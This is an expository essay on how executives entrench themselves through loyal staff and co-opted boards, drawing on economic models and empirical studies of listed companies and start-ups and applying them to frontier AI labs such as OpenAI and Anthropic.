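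As an invented example, suppose $R(I) = 2\sqrt{I}$, the manager's ability is 10, the replacement's is 8, and investment costs 1 per unit. The best investment is 100 units, which makes the company worth 100. But a manager who owns 20% of the shares and collects as pay half the gap between the company's value under the manager and under the replacement will invest 196 units. The company's value falls to 84, but the gap widens from 40 to 56, and the manager's pay and shares together are worth 39.2 instead of 36. Even if the board later recognises the waste, dismissing the manager would lose the company money, because the investment has already been made and the replacement would run it worse.

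Shleifer and Vishny say that hiring ordinary workers as supporters does little to protect a manager, because a successor can easily fire them. Employees who contribute more to profits than they cost offer better protection, because some of them will quit if the manager leaves. The manager can win their loyalty with informal promises of promotion, perks and high future pay, which lapse when the manager goes. These employees may also believe that the manager judges their work better than a stranger would, or cares more about their line of business. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

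A loyalty network, a group tied to a leader who hired them, promoted them or worked with them before, protects a chief executive when it includes the people whose departure would hurt the company most. The right to fire these people is of little use to a successor at a frontier lab, because the board's worry is that they will quit.

Shleifer and Vishny use the same reasoning to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing that person would have hurt shareholders. A dismissed executive can take staff and customers to a competitor. If the executive dies instead, the company probably keeps many of them, and it no longer pays the high salary. Studies of sudden deaths may therefore understate what a company would lose by dismissing the same person.

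### Good terms in return for support

*Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) explains why staff might defend a manager they feel no personal tie to. In the model, a founder sells most of a company to scattered shareholders, and the manager holds a small stake. The manager first decides how many workers get long-term contracts and at what pay. A "raider", an outside investor, then decides whether to bid for control. Whoever ends up in charge sets the remaining wages and chooses how strictly to supervise, and the workers decide whether to make an effort.

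A worker makes the effort only if being caught slacking would cost more than the effort does. If $q$ is the chance of being caught, $c$ the cost of effort and $w_0$ the wage available elsewhere, the lowest wage that works is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{c}{q}$$

Strict supervision therefore saves money on wages, but it is unpleasant work for the boss. Suppose, with invented figures, that effort costs a worker the equivalent of $10,000, and that a lax boss catches a quarter of slackers while a strict one catches half. The lax boss must pay $40,000 above the outside wage and the strict boss only $20,000. A manager who owns 2% of the shares gains $400 per worker from the lower wage, while a raider who owns half the shares gains $10,000. If each would give up $1,000 per worker to avoid supervising strictly, the manager will stay lax and pay the higher wage, while the raider will supervise strictly and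 cut pay. The workers will therefore want the manager to stay.

In this model, workers can rely on the manager to remain generous after the threat has passed, because generosity with other people's money is still the manager's best choice. The model therefore doesn't require anyone to keep a promise.

The alliance protects the manager in two ways. Long-term contracts that a new owner can't renegotiate reduce what a raider could save, perhaps to less than the cost of the bid. Workers can also resist directly by refusing to sell their shares or by lobbying. When the German steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch announced a hostile bid for its competitor Thyssen in March 1997, Thyssen's management warned that thousands of jobs were at risk. Unions, politicians and the media joined the protest, and Krupp withdrew the bid, although the companies later agreed on a friendly deal.

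Much of this fits a frontier lab badly. Labs pay researchers a great deal because competitors want the same people, so high pay does not show that researchers are allied with the chief executive, and a successor who cut pay would soon lose staff. But the central comparison still applies if the raider is replaced by a successor whom the board picks. Staff defend the current leader when they expect the next one to treat them worse.

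Pagano and Volpin note that when a company's survival is in doubt, workers may side against their leader and support a raider who offers safer jobs at lower pay. OpenAI's staff also feared for the company's survival, but their safer offer came from Microsoft and included Altman. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* also treats staff support as conditional, with employees who hold substantial voting rights backing managers who treat them well.

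### Staff as a check on the leader

In the models discussed so far, staff make a chief executive harder to control. Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2009) argue in *The Internal Governance of Firms* that staff can also control the chief executive themselves, even when shareholders are powerless.

The simplest version of their model has a selfish chief executive who is about to retire and a younger manager who will take over. The chief executive decides how much capital to leave in the company and commits to it. The manager sees this and decides how hard to work at learning the business. The company then earns its cash, and the chief executive walks off with everything not set aside. If the company starts with capital $k_0$, the chief executive leaves $k$ behind and the manager makes effort $s$, the chief executive's take is

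$$C(k_0, s) - (k - k_0)$$

Leaving more behind comes straight out of the chief executive's pocket. But the manager will inherit the company, so a better-funded future makes the manager work harder now, and that raises this year's cash. The chief executive gains from leaving another dollar behind whenever

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{ds}{dk} > 1$$

Even a chief executive who cares only about this year will invest an extra $1m in the company's future if that spurs a subordinate manager to bring in another $1.3m this year. If the company has no future, subordinates lose motivation, without needing to organise, complain or go to the board. Acharya and colleagues call this "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike".

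The check works best when the chief executive and the subordinates both contribute substantially to the company's earnings. A chief executive who produces nearly everything doesn't need to keep subordinates motivated. If the subordinates produce nearly everything, the prospect of promotion gives a manager little reason to learn, because the top job adds so little to earnings. Acharya and colleagues also think a founder with a long horizon needs no such check, since the founder already cares about the company's future. That is reassuring only if the future the founder wants is also good for everyone else.

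For this check to work, subordinates must also have a stake in the company that they could not match elsewhere. In the model, that stake is the prospect of promotion. This is realistic for large American companies, where Acharya and colleagues find that nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the company's top executives the year before. Promotion is a weaker motive at a lab whose founder may stay for decades. Unvested shares could give staff some of the same motive, since a researcher who holds them loses money if the chief executive runs the company down.

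Staff defend a leader mainly when their future depends on that leader rather than on the company. If they are relying on the leader's promises, they have reason to resist the board. Employees whose prospects would survive a change of leader have strong reason to resist a leader who is damaging the company.

Staff who own shares can side with a weak chief executive because a dismissal might destroy the value of those shares. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $2m under the present chief executive and would be worth $2.4m under a better one, but there is a one-in-four chance that the dismissal wrecks the company and makes them worthless. The shares' expected value after a dismissal is $1.8m, so the employee will defend the present chief executive even if they would have chosen someone else. If the chance of disaster were one in ten, the expected value would be $2.16m and the employee would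 favour the change.

Both effects can operate at the same company because they concern different decisions. Staff might stop a chief executive from cutting a research programme they care about and still threaten to leave if the board dismisses the same executive. A leader who has often given way to staff may even be harder to remove as a result. But the staff in these models are protecting their own interests. Whether they would also restrain a leader who endangered people outside the company depends on what kind of people work there.

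### Like-minded staff without a plot

A workforce can come to resemble its leader without anyone planning it. In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process as attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, existing staff choose applicants who seem to fit, and newcomers who turn out not to fit tend to leave. In Schneider's account, the founder's goals and character start the process, and every round of hiring and leaving makes the organisation more uniform.

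Small differences in who applies, who is hired and who stays add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all qualified researchers share a chief executive's view of how fast to develop AI. If they are twice as likely to apply as the others, they make up 67% of applicants. If applicants who share the view are also 25% more likely to get an offer, they make up 71% of new hires. If 10% of them leave each year, compared with 20% of the others, they make up 78% of those who remain after three years. This can happen even if nobody asks candidates about loyalty and the chief executive meets none of them.

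This explains a like-minded lab more simply than deliberate packing does, though an outsider who looks only at the result can't tell which one produced it. The process also continues after a crisis. When Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024, the company lost two of Altman's best-informed critics, whatever their reasons for leaving.

Agreeing with a leader's views is different from being loyal to the leader. Researchers who joined because they shared a chief executive's concern about safety may be the first to object if the chief executive drops it. But staff are a weaker check on a leader while they agree with the leader's views. Acharya and colleagues discuss a model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar in which a chief executive can more easily get a subordinate to follow a wrong course when the two have similar preferences. A subordinate with different preferences is a better safeguard, but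 works with less enthusiasm when the chief executive is right. A leader who hires for enthusiasm may therefore unintentionally lose that safeguard.

### Leaving together: an invented example

In the models above, individual employees have a reason to side with a leader, but a walkout also depends on what employees expect one another to do. Rajan and Zingales point out that widely distributed shares can help hold a company together, because people who expect it to succeed stay and so help it succeed. They add that this makes the company fragile, since one misstep can undermine that expectation.

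Imagine a company with 100 staff. Each holds shares that will be worth $2m if at least 60 people stay and nothing if fewer do. Each also has an outside offer worth $1.2m. If $p$ is the chance that enough others stay, staying is worth $2m \times p$ on average, so an employee who cares only about money stays when

$$2p > 1.2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6$$

Two outcomes are self-sustaining, depending on what staff expect each other to do. Either all 100 stay and have $2m each, or all 100 leave and have $1.2m each. Everyone would prefer the first outcome, but nobody can bring it about alone.

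Now suppose the board dismisses the chief executive, and 30 early hires are certain to leave too. The other 70 employees are indifferent to the chief executive. The company still needs 60 people, so 60 of those 70 (86%) must stay, whereas previously 60% of the whole staff was enough.

Suppose each of the 70 thinks that every other undecided colleague has a 75% chance of staying, independently of the rest. Before the dismissal, the same confidence in all 99 colleagues would have made it almost certain that enough would stay. With the 30 gone, the chance is about 3%. Staying is then worth less than $100,000 on average, compared with $1.2m for leaving, so the undecided leave as well. The early hires' departure makes staying too risky for the others, even though their opinion of their colleagues hasn't changed.

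A loyal core can also hold a company together. If 30 people were certain to stay, the company would need only 30 of the other 70, and staying would look safe even to someone with modest confidence in the rest. Rajan and Zingales describe employees who have specialised so much in one firm that they would lose out by moving, and whose presence discourages others from leaving to compete with it. Whether a lab holds together may therefore depend heavily on whether its early hires are attached to the company or to its chief executive.

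The 70's third option is to ask for the chief executive back. If the board agrees, the early hires stay and each person's shares are worth $2m again. Each of the 70 gains $800,000 compared with a walkout, so they have good reason to sign a letter demanding reinstatement.

Signing also costs much less than leaving. A person who resigns while everyone else stays gives up $800,000, while a person who signs loses nothing immediately and risks only angering the board. If the expected cost of that risk is $20,000, signing is worthwhile whenever one signature raises the chance of reinstatement by more than 2.5 percentage points. One signature among a hundred will rarely raise it that much, but the risk shrinks as more people sign, because a board can hardly punish almost all of its staff.

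A long list of signatures therefore exaggerates how many people would resign, and OpenAI's staff wrote only that they "may" do so. The board can't safely ignore the letter, though. If 41 people leave, the company falls below 60 even if everyone else stays, and 30 departures may be enough once the rest start to worry. The directors could think that more than half the signatories are bluffing and still have to give in. Staff also learn from the letter how their colleagues feel, which can make a walkout more likely than before anyone signed.

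Some of the example's simplifications make a walkout look too easy. A real company's value doesn't vanish when the forty-first person resigns, so a walkout might stop partway. Outside offers usually get worse as more people look for jobs, unless one employer promises to take everybody. Real employees also have different amounts of unvested stock to lose, and many care about the work or their colleagues as well as the money. The example can also make a walkout look too hard, because it counts every employee equally. A lab might manage without 40 of its administrators but be crippled by the loss of five researchers.

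The board in the example also does nothing after the dismissal, although it could promise $1.2m to each person who stays if the company falls below 60 people. Staying would then never pay less than leaving. If the 70 believed the promise, they would all stay and the board would never have to pay. But to be believed, the board would need access to up to about $71m when the company was worth very little. That would require a rich backer, and in November 2023 OpenAI's richest backer was offering jobs to the people who left.

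## Studies of listed companies: executives and directors chosen under the chief executive

The models explain why staff might defend a leader, but not how much protection a chief executive gets from choosing the people around them. Nobody has measured that at frontier labs. The nearest evidence comes from large listed companies, which publish the names of their directors and best-paid executives, often with the dates they joined. Researchers can therefore count how many joined after the chief executive and see whether companies with many later arrivals behave differently.

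### Executives who arrived first

Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, call a top executive "independent" if they joined the company before the current chief executive was appointed. They found that companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and that their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. The reasoning is that chief executives usually help choose their senior colleagues, so later arrivals are more likely to share the chief executive's preferences or feel indebted to them. Someone who has worked under a previous leader may be slower to accept an order just because it comes from the chief executive.

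If a chief executive has ten top executives, and eight of them joined the company before the chief executive did, the independent share is 80%. Suppose four of the eight then leave and the chief executive recruits four outsiders. The share falls to 40%, although six of the ten people are the same as before. If the chief executive had instead promoted four long-serving employees, the share would have stayed at 80%, even though all four would owe their promotion to the chief executive. The measure depends only on when people joined the company, so it misses loyalty that a leader earns by promoting people.

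The raw share also reflects things that have little to do with loyalty. It falls the longer a chief executive stays, and it is lower when the chief executive came from outside, often with instructions to shake up the management. In the working paper that became the article, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2006) therefore predicted each company's share of later arrivals from facts like these and studied only the difference between the actual and predicted shares. Suppose the predicted share of later arrivals for the company in the example is 45%. After the four replacements, its actual share is 60%, which is 15 percentage points higher, or about one standard deviation in their data. A gap of that size was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points lower the next year. (Their text gives 1.5, but their coefficients imply 1.1.) For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is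 $110 million a year.

The estimates cover 11,179 company-years between 1992 and 2002, but joining dates were often missing. In nearly four out of ten cases, Landier and colleagues knew the date for only one executive besides the chief executive, so the share could only be 0% or 100%. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. But the gaps may not be random, since companies that reported more dates also tended to have more later arrivals. The researchers adjusted for that.

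They also studied about 800 acquisitions worth more than $300 million each, splitting the buyers into halves by the adjusted measure. Four years after the deal, buyers with fewer independent executives than expected had earned their shareholders about 25% less than a standard model of share returns predicted, and the other half about 9% less. Companies with few independent executives didn't buy more often or spend more, so the difference seems to come from which companies they bought, what they paid or how well they managed them afterwards.

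The estimate of the buyers' losses depends on the method, however. Landier and colleagues also tracked portfolios of recent buyers month by month, which avoids counting overlapping deals as separate evidence. By this measure, buyers with few independent executives earned roughly what the model predicted, and the others earned more. The gap between the two groups still appeared over three and four years, but the one-year estimate was too noisy to confirm it.

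### Whether the poor results came first

A company that is doing badly often replaces its executives, so poor results could be the cause of a low independent share rather than its effect. Landier and colleagues tested this by checking whether each one predicted the other a year later. The independent share helped to predict the next year's profitability, even after taking the current year's profitability into account, but profitability didn't help to predict the next year's independent share. They found the same pattern with a gap of two years.

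Executives might still see trouble coming and leave before it reaches the accounts, so Landier and colleagues also controlled for the proportion of executives who had left in the previous year. Departures did predict worse results, but the independent share still mattered. They wrote that the extra control doesn't affect the size of their result, which seems too generous. Controlling for profitability at the start of the period had already reduced the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in the independent share from 1.1 points to 0.6, and adding departures reduced it to 0.4.

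Even that smaller figure could reflect a third factor, such as a domineering chief executive who both drives out experienced colleagues and makes bad acquisitions. Landier and colleagues considered this and found that their measure was only weakly related to formal signs of power, such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board. But a chief executive can be domineering without holding any extra title.

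A more common objection is that good chief executives last longer and so appoint more people. In that case the most successful companies should have the fewest independent executives, but Landier and colleagues found the reverse. They also adjusted for length of service, and any of this effect that remained would tend to make their result harder to detect. The objection is stronger against studies of dismissal.

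### Directors who arrived later

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, meaning they neither worked for the company nor had other close ties to it. But 47% were co-opted, and many were both. The co-opted share of the board rises the longer a chief executive stays in office, while the independent share stays about the same.

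Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues found that this relationship weakened by almost two-thirds when the share of co-opted directors rose by one standard deviation (about three more on a ten-person board). It nearly disappeared when the whole board was co-opted. The conventional measure of board independence made no detectable difference to the relationship, and co-opted directors who were formally independent seemed no better at holding the chief executive to account than other co-opted directors.

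Coles and colleagues found that dismissals on co-opted boards depended less on the share price, but this doesn't show that a co-opted board makes a chief executive's job safe. In the same regressions, where a company's shares had merely kept pace with the market, a more co-opted board was more likely to part with its chief executive. Some of this is probably mechanical, because the main regressions include only companies that had at least one forced departure, and the co-opted share tends to be near its peak when a chief executive leaves, having risen for years.

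They also had to guess which departures were dismissals, since companies often describe a sacking as a resignation. They counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. This rule wrongly counts a 55-year-old who left for a better job and misses a 62-year-old whom the board pushed out.

Good chief executives who last longer make this evidence harder to interpret, because directors may have sound reasons to forgive them. Suppose an able chief executive has a bad year 20% of the time and a weak one does 60% of the time. A board that is 90% sure its long-serving chief executive is able will still be 75% sure after one bad year. If it was only 50% sure about a newcomer, a bad year brings that down to 25%. The board might keep the long-serving chief executive and dismiss the newcomer without favouring anyone, and the long-serving one will also have more co-opted directors.

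Coles and colleagues got mostly the same results after adjusting for length of service. But they also found that length of service on its own weakened the relationship between share returns and dismissal, much as co-option did. The co-option result was no longer statistically significant in one version, which removed the part of co-option that length of service predicts and also let other features of the board affect dismissals. So patience with a proven leader could explain part of the weaker relationship. The findings on pay are harder to explain this way. One standard deviation more co-option went with about 7% more pay, or $345,000 a year, and length of service alone had no such effect. There was no sign that the extra money compensated chief executives for taking more risk.

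A change in stock exchange rules in 2002 allowed a better test of whether co-option causes these effects. The New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require that most directors be independent, and companies that fell short added new ones. These directors joined under a sitting chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen oversight also increased co-option, for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's ability. Using these companies, Coles and colleagues again found that chief executives with more co-opted boards were paid clearly more. Dismissals again responded less to poor returns, but this estimate was only marginally significant. The evidence that co-option raises pay is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects chief executives from dismissal.

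### Fraud, and who would report it

A chief executive's appointees may matter most when there is wrongdoing to conceal. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) studied the ties that chief executives form by appointing top executives and directors. It found that these ties made a company more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught. They also made the chief executive less likely to lose the job when fraud was discovered. Ties from earlier employers, schools or social organisations had no significant effect.

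The difference in how reluctant appointees and old classmates are to report a chief executive suggests that loyalty depends more on owing one's position to the chief executive than on familiarity. It could also be that chief executives who plan to break the rules choose their colleagues with that in mind. Outside ties may not be harmless either. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala, 2010) used enforcement actions by the American securities regulator from 2000 to 2006 and found a significant relationship between fraud and connections on the board, though the kind of relationship depended on the institution the connection came from.

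Researchers who study fraud see only the cases that come to light. Suppose 10% of companies with closely tied leaders commit fraud and 30% of those get caught, while 6% of other companies commit fraud and 50% of those get caught. Researchers would see the same rate, 3%, in both groups. They can estimate the rate of fraud separately from the rate of detection only by making assumptions about what affects the temptation to commit fraud and what affects the chance of detection. Nobody can check those assumptions against the frauds that stayed hidden.

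### Whether protected chief executives pay staff more

A walkout needs far more people than a company's executives and directors. Cronqvist, Heyman and colleagues (2009), in *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?*, studied ordinary employees as well, using Swedish records that link workers to their employers. Some Swedish companies have shares with up to 1,000 votes each, so a chief executive can control a company while owning fairly little of it. This lets researchers study the effects of control and ownership separately.

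A 2007 working paper by Cronqvist, Heyman and colleagues covers 285 companies and about 585,000 workers between 1995 and 2002. The researchers counted a chief executive as in control if he or she had more votes than the combined total of all other shareholders with at least 5%. After adjusting for workers' education, experience and other factors, they found that these chief executives paid their workers about 5% more, or roughly $1,900 a year per worker. But chief executives who were entitled to a larger share of the company's profits as owners paid less.

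These two effects nearly cancel for many of the chief executives in the sample. By the paper's estimates, the extra pay disappears once a controlling chief executive owns about 30% of the rights to the company's profits. Chief executives with at least 5% of the shares or votes owned 26% of these rights on average, which leaves extra pay of less than 1%. The extra pay therefore occurs mainly at companies whose chief executive has many votes but a small financial stake.

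Votes and ownership also rise together so closely that the result depends on including both in the calculation. When Cronqvist and colleagues left out either one, the other stopped being significant. They argue that both belong in the calculation because theory predicts that they push pay in opposite directions. To check the result, they repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of three-quarters of the companies and got stable answers each time. That supports the arithmetic, but a reader who doubts the theory has less reason to accept the estimate.

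The extra pay went disproportionately to senior executives and to people who worked in the same municipality as the chief executive. It was also larger for manual workers whose unions were quicker to start a dispute. Cronqvist and colleagues concluded that chief executives were spending shareholders' money on a quieter life and on pleasant relations with the people they saw most often, and perhaps on loyalty. This fits badly with Pagano and Volpin's theory that managers use generous pay to defend themselves against a takeover, because managers without control need that defence most. Companies that received a takeover bid also showed no sign of using pay in this way. The study therefore supports the idea that protected chief executives are generous to the people near them, but not the idea that this generosity protects them. The researchers had no measure of whether the better-paid staff were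 more loyal.

### The case for a friendly board and a trusted team

A chief executive's appointees can also help a company, because directors are supposed to advise as well as supervise, and the two jobs can conflict. Directors need information to give good advice, and most of it comes from the chief executive, who has good reason to withhold bad news if the board might use it as grounds for dismissal. Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* and showed that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that supervises less strictly. Schmidt (2015) found support for the model in acquisitions. When the chief executive had social ties to the board, investors reacted better to deals by companies that stood to gain most from their directors' advice, and worse to deals by companies where close supervision mattered more.

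A similar argument applies to executives. Landier and colleagues theorise that subordinates who disagree with the chief executive are a useful check but work with less enthusiasm. The researchers accept that a company full of sceptics might make fewer mistakes but be slow to commit to anything. They interpret their results as showing that the benefits of dissent outweighed the drawbacks at big American companies. The balance could differ in a fast-changing industry, where a six-month delay may do more harm than a mistake.

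Khanna and colleagues also found that appointment ties make it easier to coordinate illegal activity. These ties presumably make legal activity easier to coordinate too, since people who trust one another need fewer meetings and written assurances. A chief executive may therefore bring in former colleagues simply to get things done, and their joining dates don't show whether that was the motive.

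### Applying the findings to frontier labs

The independent-executive measure is useless when a founder is still chief executive. Nobody at Anthropic joined before Dario Amodei became chief executive, so the independent share has always been zero, and it would still be zero even if he had hired only people who disagreed with him. His co-founders would count as dependent on him, although they started the company together.

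OpenAI is a better fit, because Altman became chief executive only in 2019, more than three years after the company was founded. Brockman, Sutskever and Murati had all joined by then, so all three counted as independent executives when the board dismissed him. Sutskever and Murati gave the board its evidence, much as Landier and colleagues' theory would suggest. But Brockman resigned the same evening because Altman had gone. The measure also does not account for Altman's role in recruiting Sutskever in 2015, before Altman was chief executive.

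Co-option is also a poor guide to individual directors. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, so she counts as co-opted, yet she voted to dismiss Altman two years later. Everyone who has joined since the crisis also counts as co-opted, whether they are an old associate of Altman's or an independent-minded safety researcher. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the directors, so a director can join after the chief executive without being the chief executive's choice. Coles and colleagues use arrival dates as a proxy for influence over appointments, which works fairly well across thousands of company-years but poorly for a single board. To judge one lab, it would be better to find out who proposed each director.

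Growth also distorts the numbers. The companies in these studies were mostly large and established, and their chief executives changed the team largely by replacing people, whereas a fast-growing lab adds people. If the team of ten in the earlier example grew to 25 and nobody left, the independent share would fall from 80% to 32%.

The performance measures these researchers used are also hard to apply to most labs. Profitability is a poor measure of a company that is deliberately spending heavily to grow, and a private company has no daily share price for a board to react to. OpenAI's directors were responding to doubts about Altman's honesty and to his resistance to oversight, while the business was doing very well. Khanna and colleagues' work on concealment is closer to that situation than research on poor returns is, because it concerns whether the people around a chief executive pass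 on bad news.

None of the four studies observed staff threatening to leave. In Coles and colleagues' account, sympathetic directors protect the chief executive without any action by staff. A chief executive who influences board appointments may therefore be secure long before staff organize in support, and a mass threat to resign is more likely to matter where that influence has failed.

Executives hired under a chief executive may also depend less on that person at a lab than at an ordinary company. An executive at a steelmaker who falls out with the boss may struggle to find an equally good job, which is a reason to stay quiet. A leading AI researcher has several competitors eager to hire them, so even one whom the chief executive recently recruited can object with little risk to their career. That would make senior researchers a stronger check on the chief executive than the executives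 Landier and colleagues studied. It would also make their threat to leave more believable if they took the chief executive's side.

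## Studies of founder-led start-ups and founder control

Research on start-ups is more useful than studies of listed companies for understanding founders who have been in charge from the start, because researchers have followed start-ups through their early years and recorded what happened when founders changed how they treated staff, gave up control or lost their jobs. But almost none of these researchers measured whether staff were loyal to the founder. Most of the findings are about resignations or company performance, which are only indirect evidence of loyalty because both have many other causes.

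### The Stanford project

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, asked whether staff leave when a company abandons its founder's ideas about how to employ people. They used the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of 173 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Each had at least ten employees, and most were no more than ten years old when researchers first visited them in the mid-1990s. The researchers asked a founder what model of organisation he or she had started with, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They classified the answers by what was meant to keep staff at the company, how the company chose them and how it controlled their work. Five combinations stood out among the 153 companies with usable answers:

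| Model | What keeps staff | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Founders who started with it | Companies that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the company | Colleagues and culture | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 15 | 53% |
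| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 9 | 67% |

The other 48 founders had no clear model.

The commitment model comes closest to what people usually mean by a loyal workforce. Its founders wanted a family-like bond with staff, which Baron and colleagues call "love", and hired people who would fit in. It was the most durable model, and none of the 21 companies that started with it became a bureaucracy. Star companies depended on personal ties too, since their leading scientists had often already known the founder. A frontier lab that recruits famous researchers probably resembles a star company more than a commitment company.

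These ties don't seem to have kept founders in their jobs. Earlier work from the project found that commitment and star companies were more likely than others to bring in a chief executive who wasn't a founder, and did so sooner.

Staff turnover was higher where the model had changed more. Among companies that supplied turnover figures, Baron and colleagues estimated the relationship as

$$\sqrt{T} = 2.59 + 0.66\,d$$

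where $T$ is the percentage of staff who leave in a year and $d$ is how many of the three features had changed. A company with its founder's model intact would lose about 7% of its staff a year, and one that had changed all three features would lose about 21%. (The paper gives a gap of only 3.9 percentage points, because it squares the second term alone.) At those rates, the unchanged company would still have about three-quarters of its original staff after four years, and the changed company about four in ten. Long-serving employees seem to have left in the largest numbers. For each feature that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was nearly 5 percentage points lower.

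Turnover was higher in years when a company changed its chief executive, but this difference shrank by more than half, and was no longer statistically significant, once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes in the company's employment model. This suggests that staff were more attached to the way the company treated them than to the person in charge. There is also weak evidence that changing the model drove out more people when the original chief executive was still there. Baron and colleagues speculate that a founder who breaks their own promises constantly reminds staff of what the company used to be.

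This offers a board only limited reassurance, because only about 38 of the 327 company-years in the data included a change of chief executive, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. New chief executives tended to bring new models. The original model was intact at 64% of companies where a founder was still chief executive, but at only 24% of the others. However, *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, which used records of start-ups across the United States, found that companies generally changed less after losing a founder. A board that replaces a founder may therefore keep its staff if the successor keeps the founder's promises, but it can't be sure that the successor will.

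Baron and colleagues also couldn't tell when each model had changed, so some companies may have changed theirs because people were already leaving. The same doubt applies to a later study from the project, *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, in which Hsu, Baron and colleagues found that companies that altered the founder's model were three times more likely to fail. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) reports that investors sometimes pressed for such changes when companies were short of money, so some of these companies were probably in trouble before they changed anything.

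A German study comes closer to measuring ties to the founder. Grimpe, Murmann and Rietzler followed 13,737 employees of 1,797 start-ups and found that they became more likely to leave after the founders handed decisions to managers. The effect was strongest among employees early in their careers and at companies with few founders. The researchers attribute this to staff losing the chance to learn from the founders and influence their decisions. This fits Rajan and Zingales' argument that people follow whoever controls access to something valuable. But employees can want access to founders for their careers without feeling any loyalty, and most employees at a lab with thousands of staff never had that access.

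### Keeping control or building value

Founders often give up control when they raise money, because investors ask for board seats in return. Noam Wasserman argued in a 2003 study of founder succession that founders can lose their jobs because their companies succeed. Once the product works, the company needs someone who can sell it and run a larger organisation, and the founder may be good at neither. A large investment at that point also gives outsiders the votes to replace the founder.

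Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, gives the example of Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats, and they replaced him with an experienced chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted he could never have done this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had cost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he paid the early costs himself for as long as he could, kept control of the board and hired his favourite Wily employees first. A founder might build a loyalty network on purpose in this way, although Cirne may simply have wanted to work with good people he knew.

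To test whether this trade-off is common, Wasserman used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups from 2005 to 2012. The median company was about six years old, had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. When he compared companies with themselves at different dates, a score one point lower was associated with a valuation about 17% higher. When he compared companies with one another, the difference was 22%. Wasserman also gives these figures as the loss from keeping a point of control, but the equivalent losses are about 15% and 18%. Companies showed the trade-off only from their third year onwards.

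Comparing a company with itself over time rules out the possibility that founders who keep control had worse companies from the start, but not that the company's luck changed. If a product suddenly takes off, investors will pay a higher price and may take board seats in the same deal. The valuation would then rise as the founder lost control, even if losing control had added nothing. Wasserman doesn't assume that the cause runs in only one direction.

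A more valuable company doesn't necessarily make the founder richer either. Suppose a founder owns half of a company worth $30 million. If giving up a point of control raises the company's value by 17% but also cuts the founder's stake to 40%, the founder's shares fall from $15 million to about $14 million. In *The founder's dilemma*, an earlier article for managers, Wasserman (2008) described the choice as between being "rich" and "king", but this founder would have both less money and less control.

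Wasserman's result on recruitment is the closest this research comes to the idea that chief executives can secure their position by choosing the staff. Where the founder had personally attracted the executives, a founder was about 13 percentage points more likely to still be chief executive, after adjusting for other differences between companies. Where an investor on the board had attracted them, a founder was about 16 points less likely to still be chief executive. But founders who recruited executives were no more likely to control the board.

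Loyal executives could explain this pattern, since they might resist a change of leader even without votes. The founder's ability could also explain it, because a founder whom good people want to join is probably worth keeping. Timing may matter too, since a founder who loses the top job early has less chance to recruit anyone. In Wasserman's other figures, companies whose founders had recruited executives were worth more than other companies, but comparisons of the same company over time showed no such increase. This makes it less likely that the recruitment itself added the value, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

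Wasserman expected the trade-off to be stronger in industries that need a lot of capital, but he found no clear difference. Musk and Anthropic's founders have kept a majority of shareholder votes, even though frontier labs need far more capital than the companies he studied. Investors who are eager to own part of a company may accept terms that they would refuse from an ordinary start-up.

### When investors replace a founder

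Companies that replace a founder tend to do worse than companies that don't, but this may only be because investors step in when a company is struggling. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to separate the effect of replacement from the reasons for it. They studied 11,929 American start-ups backed by venture capitalists. About 15% replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed in another role.

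Ewens and Marx needed something that made replacing a founder more likely but was unrelated to how well the company was doing, so they used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining a competitor. They identified 14 states that changed these laws between 1995 and 2016. Investors could hire experienced executives more easily in states that loosened the law, and they replaced more founders there and fewer in states that tightened it. By using only the differences in replacement that came from the law, Ewens and Marx could estimate the effect of replacing a founder without counting a company's earlier troubles as a result of the replacement.

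This reversed the finding. Replacing a founder made a company more likely to go public or be sold on good terms. The benefit was larger when the founder had held a top job, and seemed larger when the founder then left the company altogether. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs (2016)* reaches a similar conclusion about replacements led by prominent investors.

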